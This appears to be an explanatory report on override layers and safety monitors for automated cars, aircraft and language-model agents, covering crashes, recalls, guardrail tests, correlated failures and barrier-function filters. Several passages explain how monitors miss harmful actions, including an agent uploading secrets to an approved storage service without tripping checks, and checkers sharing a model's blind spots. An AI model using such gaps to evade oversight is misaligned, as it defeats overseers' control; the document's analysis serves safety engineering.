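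Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber resolved both obstacles to running the two systems together by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. It also dropped the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed, so that the car could reach full permitted braking in about a third of a second. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

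In Uber's own simulation, the revised system identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The new rules handled the case that had prompted them, but this is little evidence of how they would handle the next unfamiliar case. Keeping an object's history should still help with many kinds of objects that don't fit the labels well.

### Shields outside their model

A shield classifies situations using the states of the model it was computed from. If the real system enters a state that the model omitted or treated as unreachable, the shield has no precomputed response.

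In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) computed shields for a driving simulator, including one meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians near a crosswalk. Its model advanced in half-second steps, and a pedestrian could move one metre in any direction per step. That is 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk. Someone running at twice that speed would soon reach a position that the model had ruled out.

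Cano Córdoba writes that the shield's behaviour in such situations is "undefined". The result depends on how a programmer wrote the surrounding code. It might pick the nearest state in the model, pass the command through unchanged or stop with an error, and the safety proof doesn't cover any of these outcomes.

The simulated cars occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe strategy, because the model rounded continuous positions and speeds to a grid. The cars did not break the safety rule in any of these episodes. The model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, which probably left some margin for such errors.

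A finer grid would reduce the rounding errors but would not account for the runner. A model that allows for faster pedestrians would, but it would also make the shield brake earlier for everybody. Cano Córdoba warns that shields already tend to be too cautious, which limits the system's performance and can make users trust it less.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) argues that systems should be checked while they run, because engineers cannot model all unexpected behaviour in advance. This is a good reason to use a shield, but also to doubt any shield that relies on a detailed model of its surroundings.

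Designers can at least decide what the shield should do when one of its assumptions fails. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), in which Bloem and colleagues introduced the method, assumes that the controlled system rarely makes errors. After an error, the shield may change the system's outputs for a fixed number of steps. If a second error occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the critical rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small. The shield can detect a second error by checking outputs against its specification, but a similar mode for a changed environment would need some way to detect the change.

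### A test of adding more rules

Another remedy for missing cases is to write more rules. Yang, an independent researcher, tested this on AgentTrust, a guardrail that gives each of an agent's actions one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or send to a person for review. Its 170 rules match patterns in the action's text, such as a command to delete every file on a machine.

The rules gave the right verdict on 95.4 per cent of 630 actions of the kinds they were designed for. This figure may be too high, because developers had corrected the rules since creating that test set. On 189 realistic actions from a new set, accuracy was 48.1 per cent. Yang then used separate development examples to write additional rules for cloud services and related software, and tested them on the same 189 actions.

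| Result on 189 new actions | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 48.1% | 56.1% | 85.2% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, or allowed with a warning | 52.9% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| Harmless actions given any verdict except "allow" | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.7% |

The added rules raised accuracy from 48 to 56 per cent, which amounts to about 15 more correct verdicts. They also cut the share of missed dangerous actions by more than a third without causing more false alarms. Yang presents the accuracy gain as a failure, but the reduction in missed actions is useful for a layer whose main job is to prevent harm, even though the layer still let through a third of the dangerous actions.

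According to Yang, some threats have a recognisable form and others depend on intent. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may run exactly the same command to read a stored password, and no rule based only on the command can allow the engineer and block the thief. Yang says this is why the added rules did not improve results in any category that depends on intent.

The detailed results do not quite support this. Accuracy stayed the same for databases, software packages and monitoring. But it improved in two other categories that Yang's results table also marks as dependent on intent, rising from 52 to 65 per cent for outgoing network traffic and from 36 to 48 per cent for automated software deployment. The categories contain about 24 actions on average, so a single action can shift a score by roughly four points.

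The argument about identical commands is sound, but it applies only to rules that use the command alone. A rule can also use the user's request, earlier tool calls or the state of a database. LeanGuard uses some of this information, and Hua and colleagues caught more violations once the agents' software recorded more facts. Yang did not test such rules against the new actions.

Yang also has a stake in the result, having written both the rules and the system meant to improve on them. In that system, a language model judges the actions that rules cannot settle. However, an independent annotator relabelled the new test set without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well. The new actions do not seem to have been much harder in general, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.0 per cent on the 630 familiar actions and 85.2 per cent on the new ones, while the rules lost almost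 half their accuracy. Yang acknowledges that real traffic would contain a different mix of actions.

### Recognising when the operating domain has ended

Engineers often deal with unforeseen situations by restricting the system's operating domain to conditions in which the rules are known to work, such as certain roads, weather and tools.

Some restrictions work well because the system can measure the relevant quantity directly. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. At the original braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from about 29 metres to 9, so a late reaction does less damage even if the software cannot identify the object ahead. A limit on which tools an agent may call is similarly easy to enforce.

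Conditions in the outside world are harder to check. Before the crash, Uber's software could drive only on routes that the company had mapped, and it verified its position continuously. Uber also excluded heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operator to observe that limit. Neither restriction would have prevented the crash in Tempe, because the car was on a mapped route in dry weather. It was also traveling at a permitted speed, and Uber allowed testing at night. Uber's official operating domain included that stretch of road, where people sometimes crossed.

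Excluding "roads where people cross away from crosswalks" would not have been practical in a city. Uber could have ruled out particular streets, but a pedestrian can step into any street. The car would still have had to recognise the situation after it arose, which it had failed to do.

A system can recognize a hazard correctly and still respond too weakly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 robotaxis. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo slowed down and then drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions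 and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Cars therefore have to judge flooded roads less often, but a flood can still appear where neither the forecast nor the map shows one.

A second Waymo recall, in July 2026, involved motorway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a car might enter one at speed: it failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Neither recall's defect description attributes the behaviour to a fixed rule or a learned component, so the recalls are evidence that staying within safe conditions is difficult, but not evidence about rules in particular.

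Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, includes software meant to detect when glare, fog or similar conditions reduce visibility too far. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) to an engineering analysis. According to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the agency is examining whether the system may fail to detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that officials knew of nine incidents that could be linked to the problem, one of them fatal. NHTSA had not concluded that the software was defective. The software does not have final authority, because the driver is supposed to stay attentive and take over when necessary, but a late warning leaves the driver little time to act.

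The same difficulty affects Yang's design for agents, which relies on the rules for familiar kinds of action and gives the language model priority on unfamiliar ones. In the experiments, the test set an action came from determined which took priority. In deployment, actions are not labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, so the guardrail would have to classify them.

Some signs of unfamiliarity are easy to check. A layer with an explicit model can check whether each new observation is possible under that model. If a pedestrian moves two metres in a time step for which the model allows only one, the shield can switch to a fallback immediately instead of continuing in an undefined state. In Tempe, the label on a single object changed repeatedly over about four seconds, which suggested that none of the available labels fitted it. A rule could have slowed the car for any nearby object whose label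 kept changing.

Such checks have the same weakness as other rules, because someone has to choose which signs to look for. They also react only after the model has failed, and by then a fallback that was safe half a second earlier may no longer be safe. An agent that uploads secrets to an approved storage service may not set off any of them, since each fact about the upload looks normal on its own.

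## Blind spots the layer shares with the model

Even with correct rules and familiar conditions, an override layer can approve a harmful proposal because whatever caused the learned model's error also caused the layer to err. Suppose tests show that the model and the layer each get one situation in 1,000 wrong. Multiplying the two rates to predict harm once in a million situations is valid only if the layer is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong than at other times. Often it is much more likely, so harm occurs more frequently than the multiplication predicts.

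### What a layer and a model can share

The most obvious source of shared blind spots is a shared sensor. A blocked camera can make the planner and the monitor fail together (a common-cause failure), even if different companies wrote them in different languages.

Many layers use the main system's list of nearby objects, which usually comes from a neural network, instead of reading sensors themselves. A following-distance rule can calculate the right gap to every car on the list, but it does nothing about a car that is missing from it. A shared map causes the same problem if it shows a closed lane as open. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that a predictor and an evaluator that share data and internal representations can fail together.

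The layer can also share the model's blind spots through its training data or the people who build it. If a rule relies on a learned classifier, that classifier may have the same gaps in its training data as the model it helps to check. The same applies to checkers built with AI, such as Waymo's onboard validator. A team that forgot about wheelchair users when it collected training images may forget them again when it writes the rules.

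Guardrails for language-model agents have a further problem, because formal rules need facts in a fixed form and much of what an agent handles is free text. Some designs use a language model as a parser to extract the facts. Suppose a customer writes, "Yes, go ahead, as long as it's under £50." If the agent and the parser both miss the condition, the guardrail will apply its rules correctly to a recorded approval and let an £80 payment through. One of the consent records in the LeanGuard tests had this kind of error.

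Designers often have good reasons to let the override layer share components with the model. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) considers a monitor that checks a car's plan several steps ahead and so needs a detailed picture of the surroundings. If conventional software builds that picture, it will probably be less accurate than the learned one and cause false alarms. (If it were just as accurate, the main system could use it too.) If the monitor has its own neural network, engineers still have to find a way to trust a neural network, and this one will probably get less money and testing than the first. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer to let the monitor use the main system's picture, or a close relative of it, and to put the effort into making that picture accurate.

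They do recommend monitors with their own sensors for narrower jobs, such as last-second braking and checking that the car is still in its operating domain. But a monitor without access to the main system's plan can also do harm. If the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a separate lane-keeping function might steer it back towards the cyclist.

### Why two good programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for almost any program. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the consequences in 1985. They imagined picking programs at random from all those that competent teams might write for a task. The difficulty of a situation, written θ (theta), is the fraction of those programs that would fail in it. Two programs picked separately will both fail in that situation with probability θ². Averaged over all situations,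 this gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. Unless all situations are equally difficult, the variance is positive and joint failure is more likely than it would be under independence.

Suppose 1 per cent of situations are hard, and the model and the layer each fail in half of them. In all other situations, each fails one time in 10,000.

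| Situations | Share of all situations | Each one fails | Both fail | Contribution to joint failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% | about 0.000001% |

On average, the model and the layer each fail in about 0.51 per cent of situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in 0.0026 per cent of situations (0.51 per cent squared). The true rate is 0.25 per cent, nearly 100 times higher.

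In a test on an ordinary mix of situations, this layer would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Yet it would catch only about half of the model's failures, because 98 per cent of them happen in the hard situations, where the layer is right only half the time. A second layer of the same quality would only halve the joint failure rate again, to 0.125 per cent.

The formula assumes that, in a given situation, the two programs fail independently. A blocked camera that both programs use breaks this assumption and makes joint failure more likely, since both may fail every time the camera is blocked.

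The formula also assumes that both programs come from the same pool, which makes it too pessimistic for some override layers. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to programs developed by different methods, which may find different situations difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of difficulty coincide and can be negative. If the hard 1 per cent of situations for the model in the example did not overlap with the hard 1 per cent for the layer, both would fail in only about 0.0001 per cent of situations, well below what independence predicts. A simple geometric check on a neural network could come close to this rate if it works well in the scenes where the network tends to fail.

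### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. The predicted benefits depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

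Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

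Twenty-three of the versions were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. The difference was 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to detect when three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers checked for an angle of 180 degrees at one of the points but forgot that the angle is zero if that point is at the end of the line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The programmers had misunderstood the geometry or the arithmetic in the same way, and Knight and Leveson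 did not blame the specification. The common faults they examined involved programs from both universities.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be much less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that they are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million cases, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with a prediction of 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, many programs drew the circle through all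 three, which is sometimes too large.

Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared failures. In 146 cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very faulty program, which failed 10,469 times, and two correct programs can outvote a faulty one. Voting could not correct a mistake that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

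Measuring the joint failure rate of a particular model and layer directly would be better, but this takes too long for very reliable systems. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes roughly a billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

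### Correlated errors among language models

Language models now draft rules for override layers, write their code and extract facts for them, so errors that models share can enter a layer even when its final check is entirely rule-based. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

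A guardrail that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's raises an alarm only if the two differ, so a shared error looks like confirmation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

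Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. The nine models came from seven developers, and they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The calculation uses the average correlation between the judges' errors, written φ (phi):

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

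Correlations between pairs of models may understate the risk that a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, however, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by every model.

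A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether simple claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. In the Eckhardt and Lee example above, ρ would be about 0.49.

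Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A checker's accuracy mattered more than its family, so replacing an accurate checker with a less accurate one from another company may not help.

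The same researchers describe an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both confidently answer that 61 is larger and not smaller, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

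Programs written by different language models can also share faults. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. If one language model writes both an agent's tools and the guardrail for them, the two are therefore likely to share some mistakes.

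None of these experiments measured a learned model together with its rule-based layer, so their figures do not apply directly to that combination. A language model's reading errors can affect a fixed rule that compares a payment with a database limit only if a language model wrote the rule or supplied one of the numbers.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich lowered its nose near 31,000 feet without a command from the pilots. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, traced this to the angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so an automatic protection pushes the nose down before that happens.

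Two of the three vanes had frozen in place during the climb. Their readings were harmless at first, but the angle at which the protection activates decreases as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed, that angle fell below the frozen readings, and the protection responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots levelled it by holding the control stick back. After consulting engineers on the ground, they disabled the protection by switching off units that supplied it with data, and landed safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then issued an emergency directive warning that, in the worst case, pulling the stick all the way back would not stop such a descent.

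The protection was rule-based and could override the pilots' stick commands, but it lacked final authority because they could disable it. It also overrode people, but the lesson about sensors still applies to learned models. Three identical vanes protect against one random fault, but the same icy air can freeze two of them at similar angles. A computer that rejects the outlier may then discard the only correct reading.

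The pilots could tell from their other instruments, which the protection did not use, that the aircraft was not stalling. They recovered by calling an engineer and switching off the protection, which a learned controller under a layer with final authority could not have done. If the controller had relied on the same vanes, it might have commanded the dive itself, and the layer would have allowed it. If it had used other instruments and commanded level flight, the layer would have overridden it repeatedly.

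### A second way of seeing obstacles

One remedy is to give the layer its own perception system. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer for cars. The paper examines four fatal crashes involving automated driving for which investigators had published reports, including Uber's in Tempe. In each, the software failed to detect something in the car's path or disregarded it.

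The layer uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and a conventional geometric algorithm that compares the points where neighbouring beams land. The line from one point to the next is nearly level on a flat road but rises steeply on an obstacle. The layer doesn't need to identify the obstacle. It brakes if the neural network's list of objects does not cover the obstacle and the car could hit it before stopping.

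Because the algorithm is simple, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. From this they derived a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

- a is the car's braking deceleration.
- L is the longest delay before it brakes.
- D is the distance within which it must stop.

In the simulation, the car could brake at 7.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was 0.75 metres high. The limit was 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h), with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Below that speed, the layer was as effective at preventing collisions as braking from the start of each run.

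The algorithm also did well on real LiDAR recordings. Sixteen clear-weather scenes from a Waymo dataset contained 7,565 instances of an obstacle that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to the algorithm splitting an obstacle into pieces.

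These results do not show how often the network and the layer would fail together. The simulated faults altered the network's output but left the LiDAR data intact, whereas a real fault could affect both the output and the data. Perception Simplex requires a separate algorithm but not a separate sensor, and many cars' neural networks also use LiDAR.

Bansal and colleagues estimate, for example, that haze shortens LiDAR's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. In haze, the simulated sensor's range would fall from 100 metres to 10, and the formula would give a speed limit of about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). In dense fog, the range would be one metre, but the lowest beam first reaches the ground 3.9 metres away. The algorithm needs a point on the ground to start from, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed. The layer also needs a measurement of how dense the fog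 is, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

The guarantee covers obstacles of at least the chosen height that are stationary or moving away. It doesn't cover a car crossing at a junction, nor does it cover false alarms, because the analysis leaves out the parts of the algorithm that reduce them. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would reduce the dependence on LiDAR. Jha and colleagues consider it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but see no reason to expect this of different interpretations of one sensor's data. However, another sensor costs money, and someone must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree.

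A cheaper approach keeps the learned perception and allows for its errors. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a second neural network to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced each output of a car's vision system. The controller then acts on the riskiest situation in that range. In simulation, this kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios, such as driving in fog, that had led to safety violations. The corrected journeys were only 2.8 per cent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to cases where the true situation lay outside the estimated range. The second network learned its ranges from data, so conditions missing from that data can make both the correction and the original vision system fail.

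### Evidence that a small monitor can check

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor with its own simplified perception cannot meet three requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions in a wide range of typical conditions. For example, LiDAR beams bounce off snowflakes, so a simple monitor that brakes whenever a few beams return early will brake for snow. If it waits until most beams return early, it may miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow properly takes complicated software.

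Their solution is to have the complicated main controller find the evidence and a small monitor check it. To drive straight on, the controller must submit a certificate, which is a set of LiDAR points showing that beams travelled unobstructed down the lane. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose points but cannot invent them. The monitor checks that the signatures are valid, that the points span the lane with small enough gaps between them, and that they lie beyond the car's stopping distance.

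The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The controller left out the points that had landed on confetti, and the remaining points were dense enough for the monitor to approve the certificate. They then made the controller misclassify thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, as snow. Without the points on the cables, the certificate had gaps, and the monitor rejected it. The monitor had 82 lines of code, and the controller had 2,231.

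This design handles a blocked sensor well. A layer that checks for obstacles may approve if it receives no data, but this controller requires positive evidence that the road is clear, so missing points lead to rejection. In dense fog, the car would stop. But the controller also intervenes unnecessarily whenever the road is clear and the data doesn't confirm it.

The monitor still depends on accurate sensor readings. A signature proves that a reading came from the LiDAR unit, but the reading can still be wrong. If a beam passes through a sheet of glass and lands on the road beyond, a correctly working controller can submit that point and the monitor will accept it. In the current design, the certificate contains readings from the controller's own sensors, though Chow and colleagues suggest that a monitor could take readings from an additional sensor at places the controller specifies.

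The size of the permitted gaps between points is another shared assumption. One setting rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph, so it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would require more points and more time to check them.

Certificates are weaker when the evidence depends on interpretation. For lane markings, the controller submits a camera image and the lines it has found, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. Sunlight reflected on a concrete barrier could meet all these conditions. Chow and colleagues therefore added LiDAR points to show that the lines lie on the ground. But the controller also calculates where the ground is, and the monitor accepts the result without checking it. An error in that calculation can lead the controller to propose a false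 lane and the monitor to approve it.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby propose avoiding the problem of correlated failures by estimating how likely the checker is to have any faults, instead of how often it fails. A program of a few dozen lines with a computer-checked proof might have none, whereas a large neural network almost certainly has some.

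Let p_A be the chance that the main system fails in a random situation, and p_B the probability that the checker is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying is valid here, although it was a mistake with two failure rates, because a finished checker either has a fault or does not, and a difficult situation cannot introduce one. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst about a faulty checker, that it fails every time the main system does, so correlation between the two cannot make the result any worse.

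In the earlier example, the model failed in 0.51 per cent of situations. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the checker is imperfect, the bound on joint failure is about 0.005 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the 0.25 per cent calculated before. This bound reflects the engineer's uncertainty about whether the checker is perfect. If the checker is in fact imperfect, the joint failure rate could be as high as 0.51 per cent.

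A 1 per cent chance that the checker contains any fault is a much stronger claim than a 1 per cent failure rate, and tests alone cannot establish it. It requires proofs, exhaustive analysis and expert judgement, which are practical only if the checker is small. The 82-line LiDAR monitor may be small enough, but AgentTrust's set of 170 text patterns is not. Each new rule could also introduce a fault, so a team that keeps patching its layer after incidents cannot keep relying on the original argument.

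The product applies only to missed interventions. If a faulty checker brakes for no reason, that mistake is enough to cause harm, however reliable the main system is. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such failures separately.

A "perfect" checker must also never let the harm through, and matching its specification does not guarantee that. LeanGuard's proof, for example, cannot rule out a missing rule. Similar doubts often apply to the main system. If the engineers misjudged how the sensors behave in fog, they may have overestimated both the model and the checker.

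Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability, C, that some shared assumption is so badly wrong that both systems fail. The bound becomes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In the example, if C is only 0.1 per cent, the bound rises from 0.005 to 0.105 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared assumption. Proving the checker's code flawless would lower the bound only to 0.1 per cent, while halving the doubt about the sensors would lower it to about 0.055 per cent.

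## Deciding when the layer steps in

An override layer with sound rules and accurate inputs can still fail by acting at the wrong time. If it acts too late, the fallback can no longer prevent the harm. Acting too early or too often causes false interventions.

### The last moment at which braking works

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The layer has to decide to brake before the obstacle is that close, because the sensor needs time to deliver a reading, the computer needs time to evaluate it, and the brakes need time to build up force. The reading that triggers braking must therefore show a distance of at least:

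vτ + v²/(2b)

- v is the car's speed.
- τ (tau) is the total delay from the sensor's measurement to full braking.
- b is the hardest the car can brake.

If sensing takes 0.1 seconds, computing 0.05 and the brakes 0.15, the car covers 6 metres during the delay, so the trigger distance is 31 metres. If the layer checks ten times a second, the car may pass that point just after a check, which can add as much as 2 metres. If the planner is also accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared, the car is doing 20.9 metres per second by the time the brakes take hold, and the trigger distance rises from 31 metres to 33.4.

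Few systems have a formula this simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe two general ways to find the last recoverable moment. Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, though this is often impractical for complex systems. Alternatively, the layer can simulate its fallback at every check, as Auto GCAS does on the F-16. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but small errors matter more the further ahead it predicts.

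A layer with several fallbacks can often wait longer. If the next lane is empty, moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres of road, compared with 25 metres for stopping. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* applies this idea to large aircraft. The software predicts three or five escape paths and waits until all of them would hit the ground, allowing for a safety margin. It then flies the one with the most time left.

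### The smallest safe correction

Full braking at the last moment is abrupt. A safety filter can start earlier and brake more gently. At each check, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − p)², subject to ḣ + γh ≥ 0

- u is the acceleration that the filter sends to the car, within the limits of the engine and brakes. Negative values mean braking.
- p is the acceleration that the planner proposes.
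- h is the barrier function, in this case the car's spare distance, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle.
- ḣ is the rate at which h would change if the car applied u.
- γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer chooses. It limits how fast the car may use up its spare distance.

The condition lets the spare distance shrink quickly when it is large and more slowly as it runs out. At zero it must not shrink at all, so the car always has room to stop.

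For a stationary obstacle, ḣ = −v(1 + u/b). At a constant 20 metres per second, the spare distance falls by 20 metres every second. Under full braking it stays the same, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap does. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

Suppose an obstacle appears 26.5 metres ahead, which leaves 1.5 metres to spare, and γ is 4 per second. The limit on acceleration is then 8 × (4 × 1.5/20 − 1), or −5.6 metres per second squared. If the planner's command is to hold speed, the filter brakes at 5.6 instead. It leaves a command to brake at 6 unchanged.

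| γ (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to slow a car holding 20 m/s | Braking if the obstacle first appears at 26.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 m | 7.4 m/s² |
| 4 | 30 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 10 | 27 m | 2.0 m/s² |

With a small γ, the filter normally starts early and increases the braking gradually. It also makes more unnecessary corrections than it would with a large γ, for example when the planner was about to brake anyway. With a large γ, the planner keeps control for longer, but the braking then has to build up within a few metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this choice a single adjustable setting.

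Computers act in steps, so *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) requires the barrier function to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next. If that fraction is 60 per cent, 1.5 metres of spare distance may fall to 0.9 metres by the next check and 0.54 by the one after, but never below zero. In some states no available command meets this condition, and the layer then needs a separate fallback.

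### When the answer comes late

The filter formula assumes that a command takes effect immediately. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) allows for a known delay by predicting the system's state when the command takes effect and evaluating the condition there. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds, γ is 4 and the obstacle is 33 metres away. A filter that ignores the delay calculates 8 metres of spare distance and doesn't brake, while one that allows for it predicts that the car will be 27 metres away with 2 metres to spare, and brakes at 4.8 metres per second squared.

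Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, simulated a spacecraft approaching a target, with a 0.05-second delay between starting each computation and using its result. The controller was conventional, but a learned model would have the same timing problem. An ordinary filter briefly violated its barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed within its safe region. A filter with a stricter condition, which allowed for the worst possible change during the delay, never violated it.

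The designer can only make the condition so strict. In this simulation, the thrusters could guarantee a margin of up to about 0.0163 in the paper's units, and the 0.05-second delay required 0.0144. By the same calculation, a slightly slower computer, with a delay of 0.06 seconds, would have required about 0.0171 and invalidated the guarantee.

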